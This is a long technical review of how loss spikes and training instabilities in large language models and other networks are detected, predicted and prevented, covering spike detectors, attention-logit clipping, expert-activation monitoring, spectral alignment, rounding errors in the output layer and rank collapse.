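The usual responses to loss spikes date from 2022. The training loss of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM spiked about 20 times. Engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. They also replayed the suspect batches from other checkpoints, and the spikes did not return. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) treats this as evidence that bad data alone cannot explain spikes, and distinguishes a spike's immediate trigger from an underlying instability that makes a model susceptible.

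Meta's engineers had similar trouble with OPT-175B. They lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, choosing one after which the size of the last layer's activations fell instead of growing. This is an early case of an activation statistic guiding a decision in a large run, although the engineers used it to recover from a failure and not to predict one.

Later teams automated much of the work of handling loss spikes. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on the Ling models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push benchmark scores close to random guessing. When the Ling team's software detects a spike, it skips that update and puts the data back in the queue at a random later point. If the spike persists, it also lowers the learning rate.

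### How the K2 Team counted spikes

The K2 Team introduced its spike detector in *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an earlier model with 70 billion parameters. Let $y_t$ be the loss at step $t$ and $m_t$ the median loss over a trailing window that covers about 1% of the run. The median absolute deviation, $\mathrm{MAD}_t$, is the median distance between the loss and $m$ in that window. The detector gives each step the score

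$$z_t=\frac{y_t-m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

and flags the step if $z_t$ exceeds 5. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the noise follows a normal distribution. In *K2-Horizon*, a spike episode lasts until the score has stayed below 2 for three steps.

Medians suit spike detection because a brief jump in loss barely changes them. But a long stretch of high loss does raise them, and *EnergyCal* (2026), which uses a similar detector with a 101-step window, warns that the detector can miss persistently high loss.

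The detector is sensitive. In one example from the 375B model, the loss reached 1.07 against a baseline of 0.89, which gave a score of about 15, but training continued unaffected. That score puts one unit of noise at about 0.012, so a rise of 0.06 would have triggered a flag.

The K2 Team used these scores to count spikes and a much cruder rule to monitor training live. That rule triggers a rollback when every loss in a window exceeds one threshold and the largest exceeds a higher one. For the 375B model, the window was ten steps and the thresholds were 0.97 and 1.2, so the spike to 1.07 would not have triggered a rollback. Such thresholds suit only one stretch of one run. The model's ordinary loss rose after a change of data partway through training, and it still averaged 0.98 over the last 1,000 steps, which is above the lower threshold.

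### How many spikes, and when

The table gives the K2 Team's counts for every pre-training run in *K2-Horizon*. The final path is the chain of steps that led to the released model. Discarded branches are stretches of training that a later restart replaced. A rollback means going back more than 250 steps, the interval between checkpoints. The 375B model has two rows because its training had two phases with different data.

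| Run | Spikes on final path | Spikes on discarded branches | Share in first 40% of run | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7B | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7B | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32B | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36B | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

A high spike count does not always mean serious trouble. The 3.7B model had more than twice as many spikes as the 32B model but needed only one rollback, while the 32B model needed thirteen. The data alone also do not determine where a run will spike. The 3.7B and 36B models were trained on the same batch at every step and had the same peak learning rate, but the 3.7B model had 226 spikes and the 36B model had 33. The 7B and 32B models also shared their batches, and the 7B model had 509 spikes while the 32B model had 105.

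The effect of design is harder to isolate within the family. The K2 Team credits much of its model's stability to Grouped RMSNorm, which limits the size of any one normalised entry by normalising several blocks of channels separately. But the 7B model also used Grouped RMSNorm and needed more rollbacks than any other model in the family.

The two reports differ on how many spikes came late in training. In K2-V2, the vast majority came in the first 40% of training. In the 32B model, its closest counterpart, only 52% did, compared with the 40% expected from an even spread. The K2 Team suspects that the learning rate explains the difference. K2-V2's rate fell steadily to 1% of its peak, while the newer models' rates stayed at their peak throughout pre-training, except in the 0.9B model, whose rate also fell and whose spikes came early. This pattern fits the explanation, but the 0.9B model was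 also the smallest and had the highest peak rate, and K2-V2 used different data. Training one model under both schedules would be a fairer test.

After pre-training, the 375B model went through four further stages on longer texts. In the last three, the learning rate was a tenth of its earlier peak. The detector flagged ten episodes in the 24,500 steps of those three stages, or about 41 per 100,000 steps, compared with 40 in phase 1 and 30 in phase 2 on the final path of pre-training. But none of the ten scored above 5.8, while the median spike in phase 1 peaked at about 17. The spikes at the low learning rate were smaller, an improvement that a count alone would not show.

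### A spike that kept returning

Most of the phase 1 spikes in the 375B model occurred on discarded branches, so they did not affect the released weights. Some of those branches repeated the same training steps. *K2-Horizon* describes one case in which the loss rose twentyfold, to about 18, near step 199,555, and engineers restarted training from step 199,500. Six of the resumed attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked within the next few steps. Engineers then restarted from an earlier point, step 196,000, and the run passed the same steps without spiking.

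The problem soon recurred later in the run. Training resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 allowed it to continue past the problem. Since the K2 Team counts each replay separately, many of the 184 discarded spikes may come from these few hundred steps.

This episode is consistent with what Google's engineers saw in PaLM. If the order of the data stayed the same, a batch that caused a spike with one set of weights was harmless with a slightly different set. The network's state just before the batch must therefore matter, so an internal statistic might reveal the risk of a spike.

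### Whether the gradient norm gave warning

The K2 Team tested the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient at each step. Most training software already records it, although it is not an activation statistic. The team modelled the chance that a spike starts at a given step, allowing for how recently the run had spiked or restarted.

A clear signal appeared only in the last ten steps before a spike. With each one-standard-deviation rise in the log gradient norm over those steps, the odds of a spike increased 1.9-fold in phase 1 and 1.8-fold in phase 2. Changes 11 to 100 steps before a spike added no measurable predictive value. The K2 Team does not count the late rise as an independent warning because it may already be part of the spike.

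It would make a poor alarm in any case, because nearly all of its warnings would be false. In phase 1, at most about one step in 800 started a spike. A rise of one standard deviation multiplies those odds by 1.9, to about one in 400, and a rise of three standard deviations brings them to about one in 115.

This is the only proper test of a forecast in the large-run reports discussed here, and its result is negative. The earlier K2-V2 report notes that spikes in the gradient norm and the loss both cluster in the first half of training, but this does not show which comes first.

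### Clipping attention logits in Kimi K2

Other teams acted on an internal quantity without first testing whether it predicted spikes. The best-known case is Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that has no connection with the K2 models above. It has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any token. The Kimi Team trained it with Muon, an optimiser that learns more from each token than the common AdamW but more often makes attention logits explode. Attention logits are the scores that go into the softmax. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the team tracks the largest one in each head $h$ over a batch,

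$$S^h_{\max}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\max_{i,j}\,\mathbf{q}^h_i\cdot\mathbf{k}^h_j,$$

where $i$ and $j$ range over tokens in the same text. The forward pass already computes these scores, so the statistic costs almost nothing.

If a head's maximum attention score $S^h_{\max}$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, QK-Clip shrinks that head's weights after the optimiser's update. It multiplies the query and key weights by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ each, where $\gamma=\tau/S^h_{\max}$, so their product is multiplied by $\gamma$. With $\tau=100$ and a maximum of 400, both sets of weights are halved, and the same pair of tokens would then score 100. The team clips each head separately because only a few heads have exploding scores. It rejected the simpler method of capping the scores themselves because the queries and keys can keep growing even when the scores are capped.

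In a test model with 53 billion parameters and no clipping, the largest logit soon passed 1,000. In Kimi K2, the largest logit rose quickly to the cap of 100, stayed there until about 30% of the way through training, then settled at lower values without further intervention. The team reports no loss spikes in 15.5 trillion tokens.

Clipping clearly controlled the logits, but it is less certain that it prevented spikes, because nobody trained a full-size Kimi K2 without it. The Kimi Team says that logits above 1,000 usually lead to instability, but the test model that reached them was about a twentieth of the size. The count of zero spikes also comes from a plot of the loss, where a rise of 0.06 would be easy to miss. A rise of that size was enough for a flag in the 375B K2-Horizon model.

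In small experiments reported in *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026), clipping of this kind rescued both of the failing runs it was tried on, while a change confined to the softmax rescued neither. The maximum logit was a poor predictor of spikes, however, in a small transformer that learned modular addition. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) reports that it gave advance warning of 4 out of 23 spikes, whereas a statistic of the weight norm did so for all 23. Capping the maximum logit can still be worthwhile, because a cap does little harm when no spike was coming.

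The threshold of 100 is a setting for one design and does not mark where attention becomes unhealthy. Attention entropy can fall almost to zero once one score exceeds the others by 20, so a head at the cap may already attend to a single token. The threshold also may not carry over to the successor model, Kimi K3, which uses a different attention mechanism (Kimi, 2026).

### Oversized activations in IntFold

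IntFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules, is a rare case in which developers acted on the size of an activation. The gradient norm exploded before repeated loss spikes that kept the model from converging. In *IntFold* (2025), the IntFold Team traces the large gradients to an abnormally large internal vector that one part of the network passed to the next. The growth began in the later layers and spread to earlier ones as training continued.

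The team then skipped any training sample for which this vector's magnitude exceeded 40,000. If the gradient norm crossed a separate limit, training resumed from an earlier checkpoint with fresh batches. Normalising each block's output, as in sandwich normalisation, and normalising queries and keys made spikes much less frequent. This supports the team's view that values had built up in the residual stream.

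The account is plausible, but the team does not report the number of spikes, the typical warning time, or the number of samples that exceeded 40,000 harmlessly. Without that last number, the false-alarm rate cannot be calculated. Such gaps are natural when a team searches for a cause after a failure, because a large activation is easier to notice and remember when a spike follows it. The 40,000 limit would also be useless for many language models, since Gemma3-27B-it works normally with activations of 696,320.

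### Weight spectra after the loss explosions in MIST

A signal that appears only after a failure can still help diagnose it. MIST is a family of models trained on text descriptions of molecules, the largest with 1.8 billion parameters. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes jumps in MIST's training loss as spikes, but they were loss explosions because the loss did not recover.

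The team computed the largest eigenvalue associated with each layer's weight matrices before and after a loss spike. Immediately after the spike, the variation in this eigenvalue collapsed for the feed-forward weights but stayed about the same for the query, key and value weights. This points to damage in the feed-forward blocks. The collapse came after the spike, so it could not have served as a warning. The eigenvalues also describe only the weights, so the activations may have changed earlier or later.

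Wadell and colleagues also list the explanations they ruled out, which few teams do. Switching to full 32-bit precision, different hardware or a different tokenizer made no difference. They could not trace the jumps to particular data. The jumps did not occur in models with fewer than ten layers. A much lower learning rate prevented them but slowed training and left a higher final loss.

Giving less weight to older squared gradients in the optimiser and moving normalisation to the input of each block together solved the problem. The IntFold Team, by contrast, blames input normalisation for letting values accumulate. The two findings are compatible, because normalising only the input stabilises gradients in deep networks but doesn't limit the size of values in the residual stream. A change that fixes one run may therefore cause trouble in another.

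### Trouble that the loss did not show

The strongest case for monitoring activations in a large run comes from *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the Chinese company StepFun's report on its mixture-of-experts model. The developers trained the model on more than 17 trillion tokens and saw only one loss spike in the main run. Collecting the statistics from 4,096 processors produced nearly 6 million messages per training step. Combining these in the main program would have doubled the time per step, so the developers sent them to a separate server, which cut the delay to about a tenth of a second.

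In the network's deep layers, the outputs of one or two experts per layer began to grow rapidly while the median expert's output stayed the same. The StepFun team compared three versions of the run. Their losses were practically identical, but they differed in the ratio of the largest expert output to the median. The ratio exploded in the last layers without any clipping, exploded later when the team limited the experts' weights, and stayed stable when the team clipped the activations inside each expert.

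The proposed mechanism resembles the one behind massive activations, except that it starts when an expert specialises in a very common pair of tokens. Muon then strengthens the repeated updates that make the expert's output grow.

Individual experts in a mixture-of-experts model can also fail. The usual check is whether the router, which assigns tokens to experts, spreads them evenly, but the StepFun team found that an expert's activations could shrink towards zero while it still received its normal share of tokens. The team therefore recommends tracking the ratio of the smallest expert activation to the median. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of LongCat-Flash instead measured how similar the router's weights for different experts had become. StepFun's finding suggests that checks on the router alone could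 miss an expert whose activations are shrinking.

Activation statistics would not catch everything either. StepFun's early runs also had sharp, unrecoverable loss spikes caused by rounding errors in one of the optimiser's calculations. The spikes stopped when the team changed the number format for that calculation. Such errors occur after the forward and backward passes, so the activations may look normal until the next forward pass uses the damaged weights.

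The loss doesn't always show real changes in a model. During later training of the 3.7B K2-Horizon model, scores at one checkpoint fell by about 28 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and reasoning and by about 15 on school mathematics, with no spike in the loss. Both scores recovered by the next checkpoint. Nobody has reported whether any activation statistic changed at the same time.

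StepFun's comparison shows that the ratio detects runaway experts, but not how much harm they do. The team warns of numerical overflow and almost deterministic predictions, yet the loss was no worse in the run with the largest outputs. Measuring the harm would require letting the growth continue until performance suffered, and few developers would risk a full-size run for that.

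## Failures induced on purpose in smaller networks

Making a small network fail on purpose takes little compute. An experimenter can train two copies that differ in one setting, such as the learning rate, the number format or the strength of the skip connections, and choose a value that makes one copy fail. Comparing the two logs then lets the experimenter see which quantity first departed from its values in the healthy copy, and how long before the loss did.

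Wortsman and colleagues established the approach in 2023 by showing that training small transformers at a high learning rate reproduces the instabilities of much larger ones. They also used the maximum attention logit to predict instability in large models. Many later studies use the same method, including *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, which induced failures in models with 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

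A threshold found this way may hold only for the cause the experimenter chose. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) found that models with 540 million parameters began to diverge once the maximum attention logit passed about 4,000 under high learning rates, but about 1,800 under noisy training data. An alarm set at 4,000 would miss some of the failures that noisy data causes. The difference can still help with diagnosis, because a run that diverges with a maximum attention logit between 1,800 and 4,000 is more likely to have noisy data than too high a learning rate.

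### Spectral alignment

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*, looked for a signal that would have the same meaning in every model. (They are not the team that studied attention gates.) Their statistic compares a layer's inputs with its weights. A layer with weight matrix $W$ stretches one input direction more than any other. That direction is the top singular vector $\mathbf{u}_1$, and the stretching factor $\sigma_1$ is the spectral norm of $W$. The spectral alignment of input $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

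$$\mathrm{SA}_i=\frac{\mathbf{h}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_1}{\lVert\mathbf{h}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{u}_1\rVert}.$$

Qiu and colleagues argue that in a healthy layer, some inputs in a batch have positive values and others have negative ones. A batch in which nearly all values share a sign is a warning. It doesn't matter which sign they share, since $-\mathbf{u}_1$ is as valid a singular vector as $\mathbf{u}_1$. The calculation takes little compute because a few matrix-vector multiplications give a good estimate of $\mathbf{u}_1$.

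The link to failure runs through the growth of the weights. To first order, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the spectral norm by

$$\Delta\sigma_1\approx-\eta\sum_i(\mathbf{h}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_1)(\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_1),$$

where $\mathbf{g}_i$ is the gradient at the layer's output for input $i$ and $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the output direction that pairs with $\mathbf{u}_1$. If the first factor has the same sign for every input, a gradient that most inputs share pushes $\sigma_1$ the same way each time, and the contributions add up. A larger $\sigma_1$ then enlarges the activations and gradients, which can drive further growth. If the signs are mixed, a shared gradient largely cancels. Mixed signs do not guarantee safety, though. When the gradient changes sign along with the input, the products agree again, which is also how a layer learns to separate two groups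 of inputs.

The theorem covers simple feed-forward networks and assumes that the input is almost parallel to $\mathbf{u}_1$. The experiments were far from meeting this assumption. At a cosine of 0.2, the part of $\mathbf{u}_1$ perpendicular to the input is nearly five times as long as the parallel part, but the theorem requires it to be much shorter. The evidence for using spectral alignment as a warning therefore comes from the experiments.

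In the first of two induced failures, Qiu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 in 16-bit arithmetic with settings known to make it fail. The loss exploded around step 11,000. The spectral norm of the attention weights in the second layer looked abnormal from about step 8,000. In the same layer, the alignment of the inputs to the key weights became one-sided near step 6,600, and its mean fell below −0.2 by step 6,671. The change in alignment thus appeared about 4,300 steps before the explosion and 1,300 steps before the weight norm looked abnormal.

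The second experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained at a learning rate of 0.005, five times that of a stable comparison run. The mean alignment in one feed-forward matrix of the tenth layer had reached about −0.2 by step 76, well before the loss exploded around step 647. In both stable runs, the mean stayed near zero.

Other statistics gave no consistent warning in the same layers:

| Statistic | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
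|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm of weights | 7.5 was compatible with stable training | About 2.5 preceded failure |
| Spectral norm of gradients | Fell from 0.08 to 0.01 in the failing run | About 0.01 in both runs |
| Maximum activation | Left the stable run's course early | Close to the stable run until just before failure |
| Stable rank of weights | About 9 in both runs | About 400 until a sharp fall just before failure |

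The gradient norm was the most misleading measure, because it fell while the GPT-2 run was heading for failure. A maximum activation of 20 was normal in GPT-2 but a sign of failure in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Maximum activation did give an early warning in GPT-2 when compared with a stable run. The main advantage of spectral alignment is that it may not need a stable run for comparison.

Two failed runs and two stable runs are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Even if neither stable run had raised an alarm from start to finish, the true rate could still be as high as 78% of stable runs at the usual 95% confidence level. The published comparison covers much less than the full runs, with about 90 steps of stable training for GPT-2 and 275 for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

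Qiu and colleagues also chose which layers to examine after seeing where the spectral norm had grown. An engineer monitoring a training run would have to watch every layer, and each additional layer raises the chance of a false alarm. One-sided layers may be common in healthy models, whose token vectors often point in a narrow range of directions.

### Monitors for a known fault

The GPT-2 failure came from FlashAttention, a fast implementation of attention that never stores the full table of attention scores. Standard versions therefore do not return the maximum attention logit. The Kimi Team tracked this maximum with little extra computation, but other developers may have to modify the implementation or compute the scores twice.

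In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang and colleagues designed a different monitor for this fault, based on how the damage accumulates. Rounding in the backward pass adds a small error to each weight update. If the errors are biased in a consistent direction, then over $n$ samples the shared part grows in proportion to $n$ and the random part only in proportion to $\sqrt n$. After a million samples, the shared part has grown about a thousand times as much as the random part. The recent change in the weights, $\Delta W=W_t-W_{t-500}$, should then concentrate in a few directions, even while the weights as a whole look normal.

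Huang and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, one billion of them active for any token, and deliberately reduced the precision of two quantities in FlashAttention's backward pass. In the harshest setting, each number kept only its sign and its power of two, so 1.9 became 1 and 3.9 became 2. At step 15,000, the stable rank of the recent weight change was 51% of its value in an undamaged run, while the stable rank of the weights themselves was still at 96%. Loss and gradient norm were still falling, and a benchmark score was still improving. The loss began to rise around step 19,000, so the stable rank of the weight change gave about 4,000 steps of warning.

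A milder fault, which left one more binary digit, began to raise the loss at about step 36,000. Here the team also tracked the change in the product $W_qW_k^\top$, because attention scores depend on the query and key weights only through that product. At step 35,000, the effective rank of this change was 25.8% lower than in the undamaged run, compared with 16.6% lower for the separate weights.

The monitor detects the fault, but deciding when to stop the run is harder. In the harshest setting, the effective rank of the change in $W_qW_k^\top$ was about 13% below normal some 4,000 steps before the loss rose. In the mildest setting, it was 9.9% below normal at step 35,000, yet the reported loss never rose. Every comparison also used an undamaged run with the same settings, which the developers of a large model would not have. Because the monitor uses weights, these results are also only weak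 evidence about what activation statistics can detect.

The team's other monitor does use activations. The router gives each token a probability for each expert, and the monitor is the entropy of those probabilities, averaged over tokens. With 128 experts it is at most 4.85, and a value near zero means that the router gives nearly all of each token's probability to one expert. Expert loads can still be perfectly balanced if different tokens rely on different experts.

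Huang and colleagues prefer this to the similarity between the router's weights for different experts, which the LongCat-Flash team tracked. Adding the same vector to every expert's weights raises their similarity without changing any routing decision. Two released models also differ in similarity, with about 0 for GPT-OSS-120B and about 0.5 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, yet both have a routing entropy of 94.4% of the maximum.

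Higher learning rates generally made the routing entropy fall earlier and further, and smaller batches tended to keep it low. At a learning rate of 0.05, entropy stayed low even with a loss term that balances the experts. The team gives no lead time in steps for this monitor. Low entropy is not always a fault, since the released DeepSeek-V4-Flash averages only 49% of the maximum, and its entropy falls steeply in the deeper layers.

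The two monitors work best as a pair, because a change in only one of them is a good indication of whether the fault is in attention or routing. At step 15,000 of the harshest attention fault, routing entropy was within 0.6% of normal. Switching off the balancing term changed routing entropy by about 16% but the attention monitor's value by less than 2%.

### Rounding errors in the output layer

Rounding can also cause problems in the output layer, which turns each final token vector into one score, or logit, for every word in the vocabulary. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* studies runs that look healthy for most of training and then deteriorate permanently. The paper calls these failures time-bomb spikes, though the usual term is loss explosions.

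The optimiser AdamW gradually shifts all the output logits by a common amount. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But bfloat16 is coarser for larger numbers, and between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Logits of 500.4 and 501.6 are rounded to 500 and 502, so a word that should be 3.3 times as likely as another becomes 7.4 times as likely.

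The team measured this error by recomputing the logits in 32-bit arithmetic from the same final vectors. In models with 28 million parameters and a very high learning rate, the error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. To test whether the error caused the failures, the team changed only the precision of the output layer. Runs that stored the layer's weights in 16 bits and multiplied in 16 bits failed first. Runs that stored the weights in 32 bits but multiplied in 16 failed later. With 32-bit arithmetic throughout the layer, all five runs remained stable.

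The logits also grew in the 32-bit runs, so their size alone was a poor predictor of failure. Rounding error tracked the risk more closely. This is a strong result for an activation statistic, because the experimenters changed the suspected cause directly and the timing of the failures changed with it. A working alarm would still need a threshold and a count of false alarms. Engineers who suspect the output layer have several easy ways to protect it, such as penalising large logits or replacing AdamW with a simpler optimiser for that layer alone.

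In fast spikes, from which the loss recovers, a few tokens accounted for most of the increase in loss. One 162-million-parameter model had a loss of 610 on a single token. Replacing the word before that token with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7 and the largest logit from 782 to 95.

Masking just the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses removed the major spikes but made the overall training loss worse. Skipping the batches that set off a spike and restoring the earlier optimiser state only postponed the next one, which fits the evidence from PaLM that bad data alone does not cause spikes. Giving the normalisation layers learned scales also greatly reduced the fast spikes in five matched pairs of runs.

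### Activations against the loss log

None of these experiments compares its signal with a good alarm based on the loss alone. Karlov and Kravatskiy make that comparison in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*. They trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 97, a task on which the loss spikes repeatedly. For each candidate statistic, they chose a rule and threshold on one set of runs, aiming for at most two false alarms per 10,000 updates, and then tested them on new runs. They defined a spike as at least a tenfold rise in the loss and counted a warning only if it came in the 500 updates before a spike.

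The new runs contained 23 spikes. One of the simplest rules caught them all. It uses the roughness of the loss, which is the typical change from one step to the next divided by the overall variation within the last 500 steps:

$$\text{roughness}=\frac{\mathrm{SD}(x_t-x_{t-1})}{\mathrm{SD}(x_t)},\qquad x_t=\log_{10}(\text{loss at step }t).$$

The alarm goes off when roughness is low, which happens when the loss drifts smoothly and jitters little around its trend.

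Karlov and Kravatskiy designed their study around a more elaborate statistic, an estimate of the dimension of the loss history. The estimate treats each run of 20 consecutive loss values as a point and measures how fast the number of neighbouring points grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. The estimate detected 22 spikes at the same false-alarm rate as roughness. The difference of one spike between the two statistics is too small to favour either.

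An appendix gives results for many other statistics, including several that require activations. The last column of the table is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen window just before a spike has a more alarming value than a randomly chosen window elsewhere, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

| Statistic | Computed from | Spikes caught (of 23) | False alarms per 10,000 updates | AUROC |
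|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughness | Loss | 23 | 2.44 | 0.960 |
| Minimum loss | Loss | 23 | 2.34 | 0.946 |
| Dimension estimate | Loss | 22 | 2.44 | 0.949 |
| Minimum gradient norm | Gradients | 22 | 2.34 | 0.917 |
| Maximum log-sum of exponentiated output logits | Activations | 20 | 1.91 | 0.827 |
| Minimum attention entropy | Activations | 15 | 1.59 | 0.911 |
| Maximum attention logit | Activations | 4 | 1.70 | 0.645 |

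Attention entropy performed better than the count suggests. Its alarm went off less often, so it had fewer detections but also fewer false alarms. Its AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, trails that of roughness by only 0.05. Still, no activation statistic in the appendix matched roughness, which can be computed from a training log alone.

Activations could still be useful combined with the loss. Karlov and Kravatskiy scored each statistic separately, so they did not test whether attention entropy could help dismiss false alarms. Attention entropy could not have added any detections here, because roughness already detected every spike. A fair test would need failures that don't show up in the loss, like the runaway experts in StepFun's model, whose growth left the loss practically unchanged.

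The result may not extend to language models. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* describes two 2026 studies that trace this type of spike to numerical errors in the gradient of the loss, and one of them found no such spikes in GPT training. The minimum of the gradient norm gave advance warning of 22 spikes here, but in the 375B K2-Horizon run the norm gave no useful signal more than ten steps ahead.

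The false-alarm rate of 2.44 per 10,000 updates would also produce about 49 false alarms in a run of 200,000 updates. That might be acceptable if each one triggered an extra checkpoint, but not if each one stopped the run.

### Forecasts made before training

Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, try to predict instability before training starts, using one forward pass through the untrained model. For each layer, they rescale the input vectors to vary equally in all directions, then find the matrix that best predicts the layer's output from its input. The eigenvalues of that matrix show whether the layer expands or shrinks different patterns. The risk score is the share of eigenvalues with a size between 0.90 and 1.05, which correspond to patterns that the layer barely changes in size.

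The reasoning is that a layer that barely shrinks its input also fails to damp disturbances, so noise from large training steps can persist through the network. Kim and colleagues prove that a higher share raises the minimum amount of signal guaranteed to survive a layer, if the fitted matrix is close to normal (its eigenvectors are nearly perpendicular), but they do not prove that the surviving signal makes training diverge. To stabilise training, some designs start with every layer passing its input through unchanged, and these would get the highest possible risk score.

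Across many configurations, the score predicted divergence (a loss above 50 or a gradient norm above 500) with an AUROC of 0.995. This result is less impressive if the score mainly distinguishes between network designs, since an engineer already knows which design a model uses. The configurations included different kinds of normalisation. In the main comparison, networks that normalise the input of each block never diverged, while two-thirds of those without normalisation did so at high learning rates. The score also cannot reflect the learning rate, because it is computed from a forward pass before any training. Two runs that start from the same weights get the same score, even if one later fails because its learning rate is five times as high.

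Kim and colleagues also used the score to try to prevent divergence. They added a term to the loss that penalises eigenvalues above 1.05 and keeps the share of eigenvalues near 1 within a target range. In networks trained without normalisation at high learning rates, this lowered the proportion of runs that diverged from 66.7% to 12.5%.

### Rank collapse and failed repairs

That extra term acts while the network is still healthy. Hofmann and Mäder (*Force without transmission*, 2026) tested whether a similar addition can repair a network after rank collapse. They trained language models with 12 or 24 layers and about 10 million parameters, and multiplied every skip connection by a factor $\alpha$. They kept $\alpha$ at 1 for 1,500 steps, then lowered it to 0.02 over the next 1,500. With the skip connections this weak, the token vectors converged, as the theorem of Dong and colleagues would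 suggest. The stable rank of the last layer's token vectors, with the mean removed, fell from nearly 8 to below 1.5.

The loss rose to about 7.6, almost the same as that of a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency. Attention became almost uniform, with an entropy of 94% to 99% of the maximum, compared with 65% to 69% in healthy networks. An alarm for low attention entropy would therefore not have gone off. In two sets of runs, 18 networks settled into this state, and none recovered during 4,000 further steps of ordinary training.

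Hofmann and Mäder then continued training copies of the collapsed networks with extra loss terms that reward a higher rank. One was a penalty based on the stable rank, whose gradient fades as the rank approaches 1. Another was designed to keep its gradient at full strength there, and a third penalised similarity between tokens. None of them restored the rank in any network, even at four times the original strength.

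At the higher strength, the gradient of the strongest term was about 31% as large as that of the ordinary loss, so weakness was not the explanation. But that gradient barely reached the layers near the output, where the collapse became complete. The ordinary gradient did not help either, since for the query and key weights it was below one millionth in every layer of 17 of the 18 networks, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy ones. Noci and colleagues had proved that this gradient vanishes in untrained networks with identical tokens, and it also vanished in these trained networks.

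The networks regained their rank only when Hofmann and Mäder reversed the cause of the collapse by gradually raising $\alpha$ back to 1. All 18 recovered, but at values of $\alpha$ far above the 0.02 to 0.03 at which they had collapsed. Most recovered only when $\alpha$ was close to 1.

Delay made recovery harder. Among the 24-layer networks, an immediate jump to 0.3 restored the rank in eight out of ten, but the same jump after a delay of 500 steps or more restored it in none. This is some of the clearest evidence that an early alarm would be useful, at least for this type of failure.

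This type of failure may be rare, however. At an $\alpha$ of 0.03, all the 12-layer networks and some of the 24-layer ones kept their rank. With the skip connections intact, neither extreme weight decay nor very large initial weights caused a collapse. A fixed threshold on stable rank would have raised false alarms, because 24 of 26 healthy runs fell below 1.5 during their first 160 steps.

A burst of high learning rate caused a rank collapse that reversed without treatment. Hofmann and Mäder multiplied the rate by 16 for 200 steps in eight healthy 24-layer networks with intact skip connections. The stable rank fell below 1.5 within ten steps, but gradients still reached the query and key weights, and all eight networks regained their rank. The size of those gradients did not predict how long recovery would take, but the excess loss right after the burst was a much better predictor. Despite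 the recovery in rank, the networks' perplexity at the end of the experiment was still 2.4 to 2.8 times that of copies trained without the burst.

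## Whether representation rank predicts a model's quality

Hofmann and Mäder's collapsed networks had failed so badly that the loss alone would have been enough to detect the failure. A more ambitious idea is that, among models that all seem to work, smaller differences in rank show which one has learned the most. This first worked for image models trained without labels, which engineers had few other ways to evaluate.

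### Dimensional collapse in image models

Self-supervised image models learn from unlabelled pictures. In the joint-embedding design, the network receives two altered versions of a picture, such as two different crops, and learns to give them similar vectors. It could do this perfectly by giving every picture the same vector, so each training method needs a way to prevent this collapse. Contrastive methods push the vectors of different pictures apart, while methods such as VICReg add a loss term that keeps the vectors varied. These measures prevent total collapse but often leave dimensional collapse, in which the vectors vary along only some of the available dimensions.

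The training loss is a poor guide to the quality of a self-supervised model. Engineers usually train a linear classifier on the network's outputs and measure its accuracy, but that takes labels, which self-supervised training is supposed to avoid. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) proposed using the effective rank of the outputs instead. The argument is that a linear classifier can separate its inputs in more ways if they span more dimensions.

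Garrido and colleagues trained 110 models on the ImageNet photo collection with five joint-embedding methods. The models had the same architecture but differed in settings such as the learning rate, the weight decay and the strength of the terms that prevent collapse. For each model, they used 25,600 training images to compute the effective rank of the output of the projector, a small network used only during training. They then tested the accuracy of the main network on ImageNet and ten other datasets.

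Within each method, models with a higher rank generally had higher accuracy, including on most of the datasets they weren't trained on. Choosing settings by rank gave nearly the same accuracy as choosing them with ImageNet's labels. On average, rank also did better than α-ReQ, an earlier label-free score based on how fast the eigenvalues decay.

Garrido and colleagues describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. On a dataset of car photographs, the best VICReg model did not have the highest rank, and some models with full rank did poorly on ImageNet. This is unsurprising, because random noise also has full rank. They also warn against using rank to compare models trained with different methods, since the methods differ in other ways that affect accuracy.

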